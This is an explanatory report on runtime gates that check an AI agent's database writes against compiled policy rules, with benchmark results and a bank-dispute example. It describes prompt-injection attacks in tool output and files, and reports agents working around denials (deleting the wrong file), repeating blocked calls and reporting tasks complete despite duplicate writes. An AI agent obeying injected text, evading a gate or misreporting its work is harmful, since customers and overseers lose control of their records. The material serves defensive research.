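Replay also can't test a rule on a tool that the recorded agents never used. In the successful airline conversations, no agent sent a compensation certificate, so the confirmation rule for that tool was not tested. A bank could fill such gaps with cases its clerks have handled, if the files contain the facts the gate would look up.

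### Rules that reach too far, or not far enough

NOMOS's rule against modifying basic-economy flights also blocks cabin upgrades that the policy allows, although the rule looks right and passed every structural check. Another clause lets basic-economy passengers upgrade their cabin if they keep their flights, but the rule blocks the tool used to change both flights and cabins.

In the successful recorded conversations, the rule refused 15 calls, all of them attempts to change only the cabin. The team confirmed that four were wrongly refused. In the other 11, the agent may have broken a different rule, for instance in how it presented the price. Replay did not reveal the problem, because the compiled rules together refused about 72% of the calls to this tool.

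The team had also written 16 airline rules by hand as an independent standard, but these contained the same mistake and wrongly counted ten cabin changes by the unguarded agent as violations. The team found the mistake by giving a language model the whole policy and the conversation behind each refusal, asking whether the refusal was right, and comparing the answers with the recorded facts. The comparison mattered because the model was not a reliable judge. In a separate audit of 160 calls, it disagreed with the handwritten rules on 77. The model had the facts wrong in 30 of those cases, and the handwritten rules had missed a violation in only three. Most of the other disagreements were about interpretation, such as whether one "yes" can cover several changes.

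An expert reading the compiled rules would probably have approved the basic-economy rule too, since the predicate matches the sentence beside it. To see the error, the expert would also have to know everything the tool can do. An insurer with a single "update policy" tool that removes cars, adds drivers and corrects addresses could have the same problem. Splitting it into three tools would make the rules easier to write and review.

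A compiled rule can also be weaker than its clause. For AgentDojo's travel tasks, the written policy allowed the agent to create a calendar event only if the customer had asked for that title and those participants. The compiled rule checked only that the customer had asked for some change. One customer had asked the agent to send an email, and because of that request the gate allowed a calendar event that came from hidden instructions. Another compilation of the same policy, with the same model, produced a stricter rule that would have blocked the event. Replaying legitimate work would not expose this kind of error, because the weak rule blocks too little, so a firm also needs examples of forbidden calls.

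### Tests, and who writes them

Tests can supply those examples. In ToolGuard, however, a language model writes both the code and the tests, so both may contain the same misreading of a clause.

Zwerdling and colleagues therefore wrote 61 more tests by hand, 25 for requests that the code should allow and 36 for requests that it should refuse. The best model's code passed 82% on average when the model started from a human-made list of the clauses that apply to each tool, and 75% when it started from a list made by another model. Results varied widely between tools, and the code for the worst one passed only 54%. The failures included requests that the code should have allowed, often because it stopped with an error before reaching a decision.

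Those results are from 2025, and newer models seem to do better. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model compiled the airline policy into 16 rules in one attempt, and the rules gave the expected answer in 32 of 33 handwritten tests. The expected answers came from a reference set of rules that people had checked by hand. If that reference set contained an error like the one about basic economy, a compiler that made the same error would still pass.

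*ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based gate, warns that a deterministic rule can still be wrong and recommends three further kinds of test. Rule-coverage tests check that the test set exercises every rule. In a mutation test, someone deliberately puts an error in a rule and checks that at least one test fails. Independently written scenarios reduce the chance that one person's misreading ends up in both the rules and the tests.

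The 60-day limit shows why mutation tests are useful. Suppose a bank tests it with complaints made 10 and 200 days after the withdrawal. The gate handles both correctly whether it counts from the transaction or from the statement. If somebody deliberately switches the starting date and no test fails, the bank knows it needs a case in between, such as a complaint on August 10.

### What a proof covers

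A mathematical proof can show that the software follows the formal rule, but not that the rule was translated correctly from the written policy. For example, a programmer could prove that the gate always refuses disputes more than 60 days after the transaction. The proof would be valid even if the policy set a later deadline, and the bank would then turn away customers who had complained in time.

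LeanGuard's proof has the same limit. Two of the 45 rules that Sankar and colleagues tested are stricter than the benchmark's policy, and those two blocked 164 calls that the other rules would have allowed.

The guarantee also depends on whether the gate receives correct facts. In VeriGuard, a language model fills in the inputs at run time, so a function that the verifier has proved correct can still wrongly approve a dispute if the model supplies the wrong account owner.

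Policy analysers check a whole set of rules for problems. Palumbo and colleagues explain that an analyser for Datalog can find contradictions and redundant rules, and can work out when the gate would block a given action. A bank could use one to list the conditions under which its gate would refuse a dispute, and notice that they include the transaction date. Someone who knows the regulation would still have to recognize that this condition is wrong.

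In *AUTOCEDAR*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) try to give the analyser something better to check against. Their system breaks a policy into small conditions, each tied to a sentence, and a reviewer, either a person or a language model, approves them one by one. A program then calculates from the approved conditions which requests the final rules must allow and which they must refuse. A language model writes the rules in Cedar, and Cedar's analyser looks for any request that the rules would decide wrongly. If it finds one, the model receives that request as a counterexample and revises the rules.

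The team tested the system on 200 requirements for which they had a correct policy. Its rules were equivalent to the correct ones in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the rules directly. Three runs did not finish. In the remaining 19 cases, the rules passed the analyser's checks but were wrong because the approved conditions were wrong. Most of these mistakes would have given someone access that the correct policy denies.

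Vatsa and colleagues give the example of a musician who lets her band download her new album. If the system records only that a user is a "band member", members of any band can download it, and no later check can detect the error. A bank makes the same mistake if its condition for "account holder" is true of anyone with an account there.

### Clauses that never became rules

Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every relevant requirement in the policy has at least one rule, and that every rule has a requirement that justifies it. The first check can reveal a clause that the compiler left out, which a reviewer would miss even after reading all the compiled rules.

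NOMOS proposed rules from six of the airline policy's eight sections and eight of the retail policy's twelve. Some of the remaining sections may contain nothing a gate could enforce, but the retail compilation did miss enforceable clauses. It had no rule on which payment method may receive a refund, and none against exchanging an item for the same item. The handwritten standard also lacked both rules at first. When the team added them to the standard, the measured violation rate under the retail gate roughly doubled, although the gate had not changed.

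A clause can also be only partly compiled. The retail policy requires confirmation before any change to the database, but the confirmation rule NOMOS produced did not cover the tool that changes a customer's stored address. A reviewer who checked only that each clause had a rule would have missed this gap. A safer check is a grid of clauses against every write tool, with the firm explaining each empty cell.

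A firm can measure coverage by having people mark the obligations in a document and counting how many the compiler finds. Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) did this for several legal and corporate texts in *Executable Governance for AI*. Their system found 76% of the marked passages in the HIPAA Privacy Rule and 55% of those in part of the EU's AI Act, though the samples were only 43 and 20 passages. In a separate comparison, coverage with a newer model was 94% but fell to 89% after a step that merges near-duplicate rules, so merging rules can also lose obligations.

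A compiler is more likely to miss passages in a longer policy. The best model that Zwerdling and colleagues tested for linking clauses to tools found 77% of the relevant passages in the airline policy. When they added unrelated retail rules to the document, the model's overall score, which reflects both missed and wrongly chosen passages, fell from 0.80 to 0.65. They also note that an expert can strike out a wrongly chosen passage more easily than notice a missing one. A bank's procedures are usually much longer than a benchmark policy, so the expert should start from the full document rather than the compiler's list.

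A firm can also measure coverage by checking which recorded agent runs the compiled rules would block. Mondl and colleagues did this for the 88-rule medical-records policy by replaying runs from MedAgentBench, a set of medical-records tasks, through their Cedar rules. In one group of 300 runs, the agents had worked under handwritten checks for 23 of the 88 rules and had broken none of those 23. The Cedar rules would still have blocked 167 of these runs because they enforced more of the policy.

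This is good evidence that the automatic rules cover more, but weak evidence that they are right. The Cedar rules blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to write, but a gate that refused every write would have blocked all 86. MedAgentBench has no safety policy of its own, and other researchers added the 88 rules later, so some blocked calls may have been what the task asked for.

The counts for individual rules are more informative. Across all replayed runs, the rules on restating the patient's details and obtaining confirmation each fired 416 times, while the rule requiring an allergy check before prescribing fired three times. A clinic would want to test the allergy rule separately, because three firings are little evidence of whether it works. Of the rules that fired, 15 came from the written policy and 14 from checks in existing software that the team had copied into Cedar.

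### Clauses that conflict

Even if the compiler translates every clause correctly, the rules can conflict because the policy contradicts itself. One page of a clinic's policy might let patients cancel any visit by phone, while another allows only staff to cancel surgery. In Cedar, a rule that forbids an action overrides one that permits it, so the gate would refuse a patient's request to cancel surgery by phone. The clinic may want that result, but it would come from Cedar's precedence rule rather than from a decision anyone made.

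Vatsa and colleagues' system checks for such conflicts before it writes any rules. If the conditions for an action can't all be true at once, it removes them one at a time until it has the smallest group that still conflicts, which it can return for review. Datla and colleagues use a solver to find rules that require what other rules forbid in overlapping situations. They also reword a clause slightly and compile it again to see whether the rule's meaning reverses. This takes little effort and is a way to look for reversals like the one in the telecoms policy.

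If two rules require incompatible states for the same tool, such as an order that is both pending and delivered, NOMOS's gate removes the tool from both rules when it loads them. The agent can then use the tool, but neither rule protects it, so the policy's owner has to decide which rule should apply. Some clauses are too ambiguous for any compiled rule to settle.

### When the policy, the tools or the law change

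After a policy changes, the firm has to compile it again, and the new rules may differ even where the policy stayed the same. When the same model compiled the same airline policy twice, it produced ten rules in one run and eight in the other. So a bank that edits one sentence about refunds should compare all the old and new rules, not only the one about refunds.

Vatsa and colleagues limit the problem by recording which conditions came from which sentence. If a reviewer corrects one condition, the system reopens only the sentences involved, keeps the other approvals, and then checks the new rules as a whole. A firm can also make the opposite mistake of editing the policy and forgetting to recompile it. Langflow's ToolGuard component reuses the code it has generated to make later runs faster, so a change to the policy text takes effect only after the firm generates new code.

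Changes to the tools are easier to overlook because the policy stays the same. If a developer renames an input from "recipient" to "recipients", a prohibition can stop working without any error message. NOMOS repeats most of its structural checks whenever it loads the rules, but it compares inputs only during compilation, so a firm should recompile after any change to a tool. Adding a write tool is riskier because NOMOS lets the agent use any tool that no rule mentions, whereas Cedar and LeanGuard deny a call unless some rule permits it. An existing tool can also gain a function after the rules are in place, as would happen if the airline added cabin changes to its flight-change tool.

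The law can change while the policy, tools and rules stay the same, so comparing versions would not detect the change. If regulators extended the 60 days to 90, the gate would still refuse customers on day 61. NOMOS links each rule to a sentence in the policy, but the firm also needs a link from that sentence to the legal provision, like the one on CXBENCH's rule cards. The number 60 may be in the evaluator's code rather than the compiled rule, and a compliance officer would not think to look there.

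After any of these changes, the firm can replay recent conversations through the old and new versions of the gate and read every call where the results differ. If the bank corrects the starting date for the 60-day limit, for example, these calls should include late disputes that the old version refused and the new one allows. An address change among them would mean that the update had altered something else.

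## What happens when the agent tries to write?

Even if a gate's rules are correct, practical problems remain once the agent is live. A record can change while the customer is deciding, and the bank's system may not respond when the agent files a dispute. LeanGuard, the gate that Sankar and colleagues described in November 2026, has a protocol that tracks each write from the agent's proposal to a recorded outcome.

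### From proposal to outcome

For the ATM dispute, the protocol would have six steps:

1. Proposal: the agent produces an ordinary tool call, such as a request to submit a dispute with a transaction number and an amount. The runtime intercepts it before it reaches the tool.
2. Snapshot: a program called an adapter reads the bank's current records and extracts the facts the rules need, such as the transaction's owner. It labels the snapshot with a revision, a short fingerprint of the data on which the decision depends.
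3. Admission: the gate evaluates the rules and allows or denies the call.
4. Reservation: if the gate allows the call, the runtime records that the call is about to run.
5. Execution: the tool files the dispute.
6. Outcome: the runtime records that the call succeeded, that it failed, or that nobody knows.

The reservation matters when an agent sends the same dispute twice in quick succession. If the log recorded only finished calls, the gate could allow the second dispute because the first would not be in the log yet. LeanGuard makes a single-use operation unavailable as soon as it records the reservation. If the outcome is unknown, LeanGuard keeps the reservation and still counts any quota it used, so a $30 fee refund that timed out would count toward a $50 limit.

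LeanGuard allows a call only if at least one permit holds, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and nothing fails to evaluate. For the ATM dispute, the bank could write one broad permit for its dispute tools and use the three compiled rules as requirements: the customer has logged in, owns the transaction, and has approved the exact draft.

The last condition prevents LeanGuard from allowing a call just because data is missing. Suppose the bank requires an account to be "not closed", and the account's status is missing. A program that treats missing data as false would conclude that "closed" is false and "not closed" is true, so it would allow the call. LeanGuard treats the missing status as an error and denies the call.

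### Rules about earlier events

Some requirements depend on what happened before the call. LeanGuard has three operators for these:

- "Previous" tests the last relevant event. A bank could require that the last event concerning a dispute was the customer's approval, so that nothing has happened to it in between.
- "Once" tests whether something has happened at any earlier point, such as the agent reading the withdrawal it wants to dispute.
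- "Since" tests whether a condition has held continuously from some event onward, such as the session staying open since the customer logged in.

Choosing the wrong operator can let the agent write when it shouldn't. If a customer logs in at 10:00 and out at 10:10, a rule that the customer must have logged in once would still allow a write at 10:12. A rule that the session must have stayed open since the login would block it.

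The policy writer should also make the rule about reading the withdrawal count only events for that withdrawal. Otherwise, an agent handling two disputes in one conversation could satisfy the rule by reading the wrong withdrawal. Time limits work with all three operators. For example, one set of LeanGuard policies requires a confirmation within the ten minutes before a sensitive write.

### What the soundness theorem assumes

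Sankar and colleagues' proof that LeanGuard follows its formal rules includes a soundness theorem, which shows that the runtime runs a tool only after the gate has allowed the call, and that every allowed call satisfies the policy's formal meaning. To conclude that its agent can't make a change the formal policy forbids, a bank needs two assumptions that the theorem doesn't prove. First, the snapshot must be faithful. If the adapter reads the previous night's copy of the account database, the gate will apply the policy correctly to ownership records that may be out of date. Second, every consequential call must pass through the gate. A bank breaks this assumption if it gives the agent a general tool for running database commands, because the gate can't determine from the tool's name what a command will change. LeanGuard denied general shell commands in its tests for this reason.

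The design and its weak points are much older than language models. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, describes a reference monitor, a component that sits between programs and data and allows or denies each access. It must check every attempt, resist tampering, and be small enough to verify.

A gate can meet these requirements only if the firm builds the rest of the system so that the agent cannot edit the rules or write its own log entries. The verified part can be small, but the proof does not cover the adapter. At a bank with several old account systems, the adapter could easily be the larger program and the more likely source of errors.

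### Why the agent's word doesn't count

A gate that accepts only trusted evidence ignores an agent's claim that "the customer agreed". The gate in NOMOS, by Yu, Kim and Choi, takes facts only from tool result fields and the customer's own messages.

The agent may have misunderstood the customer, or somebody may have manipulated it through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in text that the agent reads. In an example from Sankar and colleagues, a customer is exchanging an item at an online shop, and a tool's output contains a hidden instruction to charge the price difference to an attacker's gift card, along with a claim that the customer has already approved. An unguarded agent follows the instruction. LeanGuard denies the call because it has no confirmation on record and the gift card isn't on the customer's account.

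A gate that ignores malicious text in a file has to ignore legitimate text there too. In a NOMOS test, a user asked a banking agent to pay a bill stored in a file, which also contained a hidden instruction to send money to an attacker. The gate blocked the transfer because the user hadn't named the attacker's account and it didn't appear in the transaction history. The same rule also blocks payment of a genuine bill if the payee's account number appears only in the file.

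The gate can make the wrong decision even when it relies on trusted sources. Yu, Kim and Choi point out that an attacker could send a customer a small unsolicited payment to appear in the account's history. A rule that allows payments to anyone in the history would allow payments to the attacker. Their tests couldn't measure this because the simulated attackers could only edit text in existing records. A bank could prevent this by limiting the rule to people the customer has paid before.

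The customer's messages are trusted, but a program still has to interpret them. NOMOS looks for certain verbs to check whether a user requested a change. It once refused a legitimate calendar entry because the user had asked to "add an event", and "add" wasn't on its list.

### What did the customer approve?

Many agents ask for permission once per tool, with buttons such as "Allow Once" or "Always Allow". *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) explains that this ignores the details of the call. A user who lets an agent read a source code file may also have let it read a password file. A bank customer who approved the dispute tool this way would have approved disputes over any transaction for any amount.

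LeanGuard's single-use approvals are much narrower. The runtime builds a proposal containing the action, its exact inputs, the record it affects, that record's revision and the details shown to the customer. An approval is valid only if the later call matches the whole proposal and the customer hasn't withdrawn the approval.

The revision protects a customer whose record changes while she is deciding. Suppose a woman is looking at the new premium for taking her son's car off the family's insurance, and before she approves the change, her husband adds a driver through the insurer's website. The revision changes, so her approval no longer matches, and the agent has to show her the new figures. The insurer has to choose carefully which data the fingerprint covers, because if it covers the whole customer file, a change to her email preferences would also void the approval.

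NOMOS's rule that a failed attempt uses up the approval can be frustrating. In one airline test, the customer confirmed a booking, but the booking tool rejected the agent's first attempt because of a formatting error. The agent corrected the call and tried again without asking the customer, so the gate blocked the second attempt. The agent then apologized for "a system restriction" and transferred the customer to a person, though it could have asked for another "yes".

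Yu, Kim and Choi defend the rule because an agent that retries on its own can drift from what the customer approved. That argument is weaker when the approval covers the exact inputs, since a changed call would fail anyway. A better reason is that an attempt that seems to have failed may have succeeded.

Even an exact match doesn't show that the customer understood the draft. In Yu and colleagues' task file for the ATM dispute, the "amount" field contains the $100 the bank debited, while the $40 difference is in a separate field that the customer isn't asked to confirm. A real customer who sees "amount: $100" may think the agent has made a mistake, or may approve it without noticing. A label such as "amount you did not receive: $40" would make the approval much better evidence that the customer understood.

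LeanGuard's proof does not cover the step that turns conversation into a consent record. If a customer says "fine, as long as it doesn't cost me anything", a person or program has to decide whether that counts as consent. In the tests, a separate call to a language model stood in for a trusted confirmation screen. It made mistakes, including an approval that left out a payment limit the customer had set.

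A judging model later flagged 182 of the calls that LeanGuard had allowed. Of these flags, 71 concerned the customer's consent, although LeanGuard had a matching confirmation on record. The model was given only the dialogue and can be wrong, so the flags aren't a count of errors, but they suggest that consent is the hardest fact to record reliably. A bank can avoid much of the interpretation by showing the customer the draft on a logged-in screen with a confirm button. On the phone, it could read the details aloud and ask the customer to press a key.

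### When nobody knows whether the write happened

Suppose the agent submits the dispute and the bank's system doesn't answer. The request may have been lost, or the system may have filed the dispute but its reply was lost. The agent sees the same timeout in both cases. If it tries again, it may file the dispute twice, and if it gives up, it may not file it at all.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on simulated services for billing, email and similar tasks. The test software caused faults and kept a hidden record of what each service had actually done. The six strongest models almost always checked whether a write had succeeded before trying again. When a write had succeeded and only the reply was lost, they repeated it in 0.5% of runs.

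They did much worse when the first request was delayed. The agent checked, found nothing and tried again, and then the original request also went through. The same six models created duplicates in 56% of these runs. When the network delivered a single request twice, the rate was 74%, and the agent received no error. All these rates apply only after a fault, so they don't measure how often a bank would see duplicates. But in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so a bank can't rely on the agent to notice duplicates.

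Li also proved that a more careful agent can't solve the problem by checking alone. Two situations can begin with the same timeout. In the first, the dispute never reached the bank's system. In the second, it is in a queue and the system will file it in an hour. Until then, every look-up in either situation shows no dispute. An agent that always finishes its task must eventually file again in the first situation. If it does so within the hour, it will also file again in the second, because it has seen the same results, and the bank will end up with two disputes.

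Waiting helps only if the bank knows the longest possible delay. If a request can take at most Δ seconds to process and its result takes up to λ seconds to appear in a look-up, the agent can safely check after Δ + λ seconds. In Li's tests with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a policy based on a two-minute limit got exactly the right number of writes in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a policy based on a one-hour limit did so in only 84%, and few customers would stay on the phone for an hour.

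Agents created fewer duplicates when they had no way to check. In that case, the strongest models asked a human operator in 87% of runs with a fault that could cause a duplicate, and 13% of the writes were duplicated. When they could check, they trusted the answer, and about 30% were duplicated. When a dispute times out, a bank may therefore do better to have staff look into it than to let the agent search for it.

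### One key for each write

Payment companies prevent duplicate charges with an idempotency key, a unique label that the client attaches to a request. Stripe saves the result of the first request with a given key and returns the same result for any repeat, so the client can safely resend a payment after a lost connection (*Idempotent requests*). Li proved that a write happens exactly once if the service runs the request for each key at most once and the client repeats the request with the same key until it gets an answer.

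The database behind the service has to store the key and the change together. If a bank stored the key first and its system crashed before filing the dispute, every repeat would look like a duplicate of a dispute that didn't exist. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) puts both in one transaction, so the database saves both or neither. If a second copy of the request arrives while the first is running, it waits. If the first succeeds, the second copy gets the same receipt, and if the first fails, its key disappears and the second may run. A client that never received an answer can look up the key later.

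When Li gave every write tool an optional key, agents used it in 98% of runs with a fault, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. When agents repeated a delayed request with its original key, none of the 432 repeats created a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or invented a new key for the second. The runtime should therefore choose the key and replace any key that the agent supplies.

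*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its inputs and a block of time. A repeat would get a new key if it fell into the next block or if the agent had reworded the reason for the dispute. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes tools that compute the key from selected inputs and store it for 24 hours by default. At a clinic, a patient who books a slot, cancels it and asks for it again the same afternoon might then get the old confirmation and no appointment. For the ATM dispute, the number of the approved draft would be a better key, because one approval should lead to one write.

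http.dev's *idempotency key* summarizes a draft web standard under which the service rejects a key that is reused with different request contents. For example, an agent that submits a dispute for $40 and then reuses the key with $100 gets an error. If the agent repeats a request while the first is still running, the service responds that the agent should wait and then retry with the same key.

Even with a key, the agent may not know whether a write succeeded. If Stripe first returns a server error, repeating the request with the same key returns the same error. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers to treat the outcome as unknown, because the payment may have gone through, and not to use a new key until they know whether it did. LeanGuard also doesn't automatically retry an operation with an unknown outcome. The firm therefore needs a process for resolving these cases, or the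 customer's dispute could stay blocked indefinitely.

Automatic retries can also bypass the gate. Many software libraries resend a failed request, so the service may receive several calls when the gate approved only one. When Li added such retries, the share of runs with exactly the right writes fell from 72% to 50%. A bank should turn off automatic retries for any write that has no key.

If a duplicate gets through, the firm can cancel it with a compensating transaction, which is another write that reverses the duplicate's effect. But this doesn't undo everything that happened in between. Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer was still charged twice, and the second charge may have caused an overdraft before the refund. The correction is also a write to a production record, so it needs its own rules and key.

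### Letting other software submit

A firm can prevent some of these problems by not giving the agent a tool that submits anything. CXBENCH does this by default through mediated submission, in which separate software, the runtime, submits the agent's draft once the customer has confirmed it. The runtime stores a fingerprint of the confirmed draft and submits the draft only if the transaction, merchant, amount and reason still match. If the agent tries to submit the dispute itself, the runtime blocks and records the attempt.

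Yu and colleagues compared mediated submission with direct submission, in which the agent had the submission tools and had to get the customer's confirmation before using them. GPT-5.4 worked on the same 120 tasks in both modes. Mediated submission looks far better at first sight.

| Scoring | Direct: right record and procedure | Mediated: right record and procedure |
|---|---|---|
| All checks | 1 of 120 (0.8%) | 25 of 120 (20.8%) |
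| Without the checks specific to submission | 22 of 120 (18.3%) | 25 of 120 (20.8%) |

Most of the difference comes from the scoring. One of the original checks failed any run in which the agent submitted a draft itself, which it is supposed to do in direct-submission mode. After the team removed all the checks specific to the submission mechanism, direct submission did 2.5 percentage points worse, with a 95% interval from 10 points worse to 5 points better. That is too uncertain to show that either mode is better.

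However, the second comparison may overstate how well direct submission works, because the team had also removed the checks on whether the customer confirmed before submission and whether the submitted fields matched the confirmed ones. When the team removed only the ban on direct submission, 9 runs passed instead of 22. Some agents may therefore have failed to get a proper confirmation, although the benchmark may also have recorded confirmations differently in the two modes.

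Mediated submission is therefore a good way to enforce rule 3. There is no good evidence that it makes the agent better at anything else, such as giving notices or checking authority. The final record was correct in 64.2% of mediated runs and 67.5% of direct runs, which is not a clear difference.

A bank can combine the two designs by sending the software's submission through the gate as well. The gate would check the login and the transaction's owner, and the submitting software would attach the key. The writes an agent should be able to submit depend on evidence about that agent.

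### After a denial

A gate can report that it didn't run a call without giving a reason. Agents often respond by repeating the call. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, agents repeated the call after 30% of these denials, compared with 22% of denials that included a reason.

In LeanGuard, the reason includes a formal record of which rules failed and the evidence behind the decision. It also includes a plain-language hint, such as a suggestion to ask the customer to confirm the exchange. The proof doesn't cover the hint, so the hint can be wrong, but a bad hint can't get a forbidden call through because the gate checks the next call too. NOMOS similarly returns the name of the rule and the policy clause behind it.

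The agent's next step should depend on why the gate denied the call. Sankar and colleagues sorted 1,613 denials from the airline, retail and telecoms tests by what would have fixed the call.

| What would have fixed the call | Denials |
|---|---|
| Using one of the agent's own tools instead of the customer's | 534 |
| Completing an earlier step, such as authentication | 298 |
| Changing the inputs | 252 |
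| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 |
| Getting the customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the policy doesn't allow the action | 153 |

In 344 of these cases, the agent should have stopped trying. An agent that keeps looking for a call the gate will allow can do damage. In one NOMOS test, a user asked an agent to delete file 11, and the gate wrongly blocked the deletion. The agent then deleted file 1. The gate allowed this because the user's message contained the number 1, though only as an item number in a list. After a denial, a firm may want to limit the agent to fixing the specific problem, asking the customer or passing the case to staff.

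LeanGuard can also search for a corrected call. It tries up to 32 changes to the inputs, in order of preference, and returns the first corrected call that Lean can prove the policy allows. Whoever writes the policy specifies which changes still respect what the user wanted. For example, if an account has spent 60 of its 100 units and the agent proposes to spend 70 more, the search could reduce the 70 to 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount.

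The search found a repair for 88 of the 252 denials caused by wrong inputs, usually within a few milliseconds. In 64 of these, the repair directed a refund to the original payment method. Sankar and colleagues ran the search on recorded conversations, so no agent has yet received a repair during a task. The proof shows that the policy allows the new call, but not that the customer would want it. If a customer asked for a refund to a gift card and the repair directs it to a credit card, the customer should hear about the change before the shop sends the refund.

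### The ATM dispute, start to finish

Suppose a bank uses a gate like LeanGuard and adds idempotency keys to its dispute system. A customer logs in and reports that the cash machine paid out $60 instead of $100. The log might look like this:

| Time | Event | Gate or runtime |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The customer logs in | Records the login |
| 10:03 | The agent looks up the withdrawal and finds a $100 debit | Allows the look-up |
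| 10:04 | The customer writes "yes, please sort it out", and the agent tries to submit a dispute for $100 | Denies the call because the customer hasn't approved a draft |
| 10:05 | The agent prepares a draft for the missing $40, and the bank's screen shows it to the customer | Stores the draft and the record's revision |
| 10:06 | The customer presses "approve" | Records an approval for this draft only |
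| 10:07 | The agent submits the draft | Allows the call, reserves it and attaches a key |
| 10:08 | The dispute system doesn't answer | Records an unknown outcome |
| 10:09 | The runtime asks the dispute system about the key | Receives the dispute number and records a success |

At 10:04, two of the three requirements hold. The customer has logged in, and the bank's records show that the withdrawal was from their account. The customer did say "yes", but before seeing a draft, so the third requirement fails. The gate returns the name of that rule with a hint to show the customer the details. Even if the customer had hung up at that point, the bank would already have had notice of the error, so the runtime should also send the blocked dispute to staff.

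By 10:07 all three requirements hold, because the submission matches the draft on the screen and the record hasn't changed since the customer approved it. The timeout a minute later leaves the reservation in place, so the gate would refuse a second submission from the agent. The key lets the runtime find the dispute the system already filed, and the agent can give the customer the dispute number.

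## How much do compiled checks reduce violations, and what do they cost?

Compiled checks stop most of the forbidden writes that agents make when the policy is only in the prompt. They also block some customer requests that the policy allows. Both effects vary widely between tests, partly because researchers count violations differently and some tests contain many more requests that the agent should refuse.

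### Writes that break the policy

Yu, Kim and Choi tested NOMOS on τ²-bench with Gemma 4 26B, a small open-weight model, as the agent. The agent attempted each of the 50 airline tasks five times and each of the 114 retail tasks four times, both with and without the gate. The prompt included the policy in both conditions. The team then replayed every write through a separate set of handwritten rules, because grading the gate by its own rules would have made it look perfect.

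| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes carried out | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Writes that broke the policy | 234 | 3 | 188 | 40 |
| Violation rate (share of writes) | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Violation rate if one "yes" can cover several changes | 36.8% | 2.6% | 13.6% | 5.3% |

The last row matters because both policies require the customer's confirmation before a change, and that clause has two plausible readings. On the strict reading, the agent needs a new "yes" for every change. On the looser one, a customer can approve several changes at once if the agent has announced them together. Without the gate, nearly half of the airline violations and more than half of the retail ones no longer count as violations on the looser reading. The gate still cuts the rate on that reading, 14-fold in airline and 2.6-fold in retail.

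With the gate, the airline agent carried out only a third as many writes, because the gate refused 226 attempts. On the strict reading, compliant writes fell only slightly, from 119 without the gate to 113 with it. On the looser reading, about 223 of the writes made without the gate were acceptable, so the gate roughly halved the number of acceptable writes. In retail, compliant writes rose on both readings.

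The three remaining airline violations all concerned baggage charges. Of the 40 remaining in retail, 21 fell under two clauses that the compiler had missed, and most of the others involved changes that needed confirmation.

Using a frontier model to compile the rules did not raise the task completion rate. The agent completed 47.6% of tasks with the ten airline rules, which its own small model had compiled. It completed 46.4% with rules that a frontier model compiled for $1.02, and 42.8% with 16 handwritten rules.

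### Credit for refusing

The airline agent also completed more tasks with the gate than without it. Its success rate rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, and its pass^5 from 20% to 32%. In retail, the success rate fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, which could be due to chance.

The airline gain is weaker evidence of better service than it seems. *PolicyGuard* classifies the same 50 airline tasks and finds that the agent should refuse the request in 24 of them. An agent that never changed a booking could therefore score close to 48%.

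Yu, Kim and Choi repeated the airline test with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Without the gate, 359 of the agent's 413 writes broke the policy. With the gate, 2 of 28 did. The agent's success rate rose from 22.8% to 46.8%, or 117 of 250 runs. It made only 28 writes across those 250 runs, so it changed nothing in at least 89 of the successful ones. The gate made this agent much better at refusing, but there is little sign that it helped customers who were entitled to a change.

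Other rule-based gates also improved airline results. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Yu, Kim and Choi) reports that four handwritten gates raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. It also cites a test of FORGE, the Datalog system, which raised successful runs from 52 of 90 to 88 of 90, though on only six selected tasks.

Palumbo and colleagues have since run FORGE on all the airline and retail tasks, with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as agents. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks, but only from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. These are much better estimates of what a firm might gain, because they cover every task and the agents were stronger. The gate typically reached a decision in less than a millisecond, and the median task took at most 7% longer.

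### What LeanGuard stopped

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with five Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on 278 airline, retail and telecoms tasks. Each model attempted each task once without the gate, once with a gate that gave no reason for a denial, and once with a gate that gave the reason.

The team replayed the 1,390 ungated runs through LeanGuard's rules and found at least 33 forbidden calls that had changed a record. With the gate, there were none. The design guarantees zero, because the gate runs only the calls that the rules allow, and the same rules define a violation.

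The 33 calls occurred in 28 runs, or 2% of the total, whereas NOMOS reports that 66% of airline writes broke the policy. Much of the gap comes from what each team counted. The LeanGuard count leaves out missing confirmations because Sankar and colleagues couldn't check afterwards whether a customer had confirmed a change. In the NOMOS tests, the confirmation rule accounted for 61% of the gate's airline refusals and 84% of its retail refusals. The LeanGuard count also excludes forbidden calls that failed for some other reason. If a bank compares two vendors' violation rates, the difference could likewise come from what each vendor counted.

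LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls across the two gated conditions. Sankar and colleagues sort them into five categories, and a call can belong to more than one.

| Category | Example | Calls stopped by the gate | Forbidden calls that changed a record without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization failure | The customer hasn't confirmed, or the record is someone else's | 572 | Confirmation not checked |
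| Invalid call | The agent calls a tool that only the customer can use | 551 | 0 |
| Missing or misplaced step | The agent cancels a flight before looking it up | 411 | 17 |
| Policy prohibition | The ticket is non-refundable | 313 | 3 |
| Wrong state | The flight has already left | 157 | 14 |

The number of calls a gate stops is a poor measure of the harm it prevents. Invalid calls made up almost a third of the total, but none of them changed a record even without a gate.

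### Lost tasks and recovery

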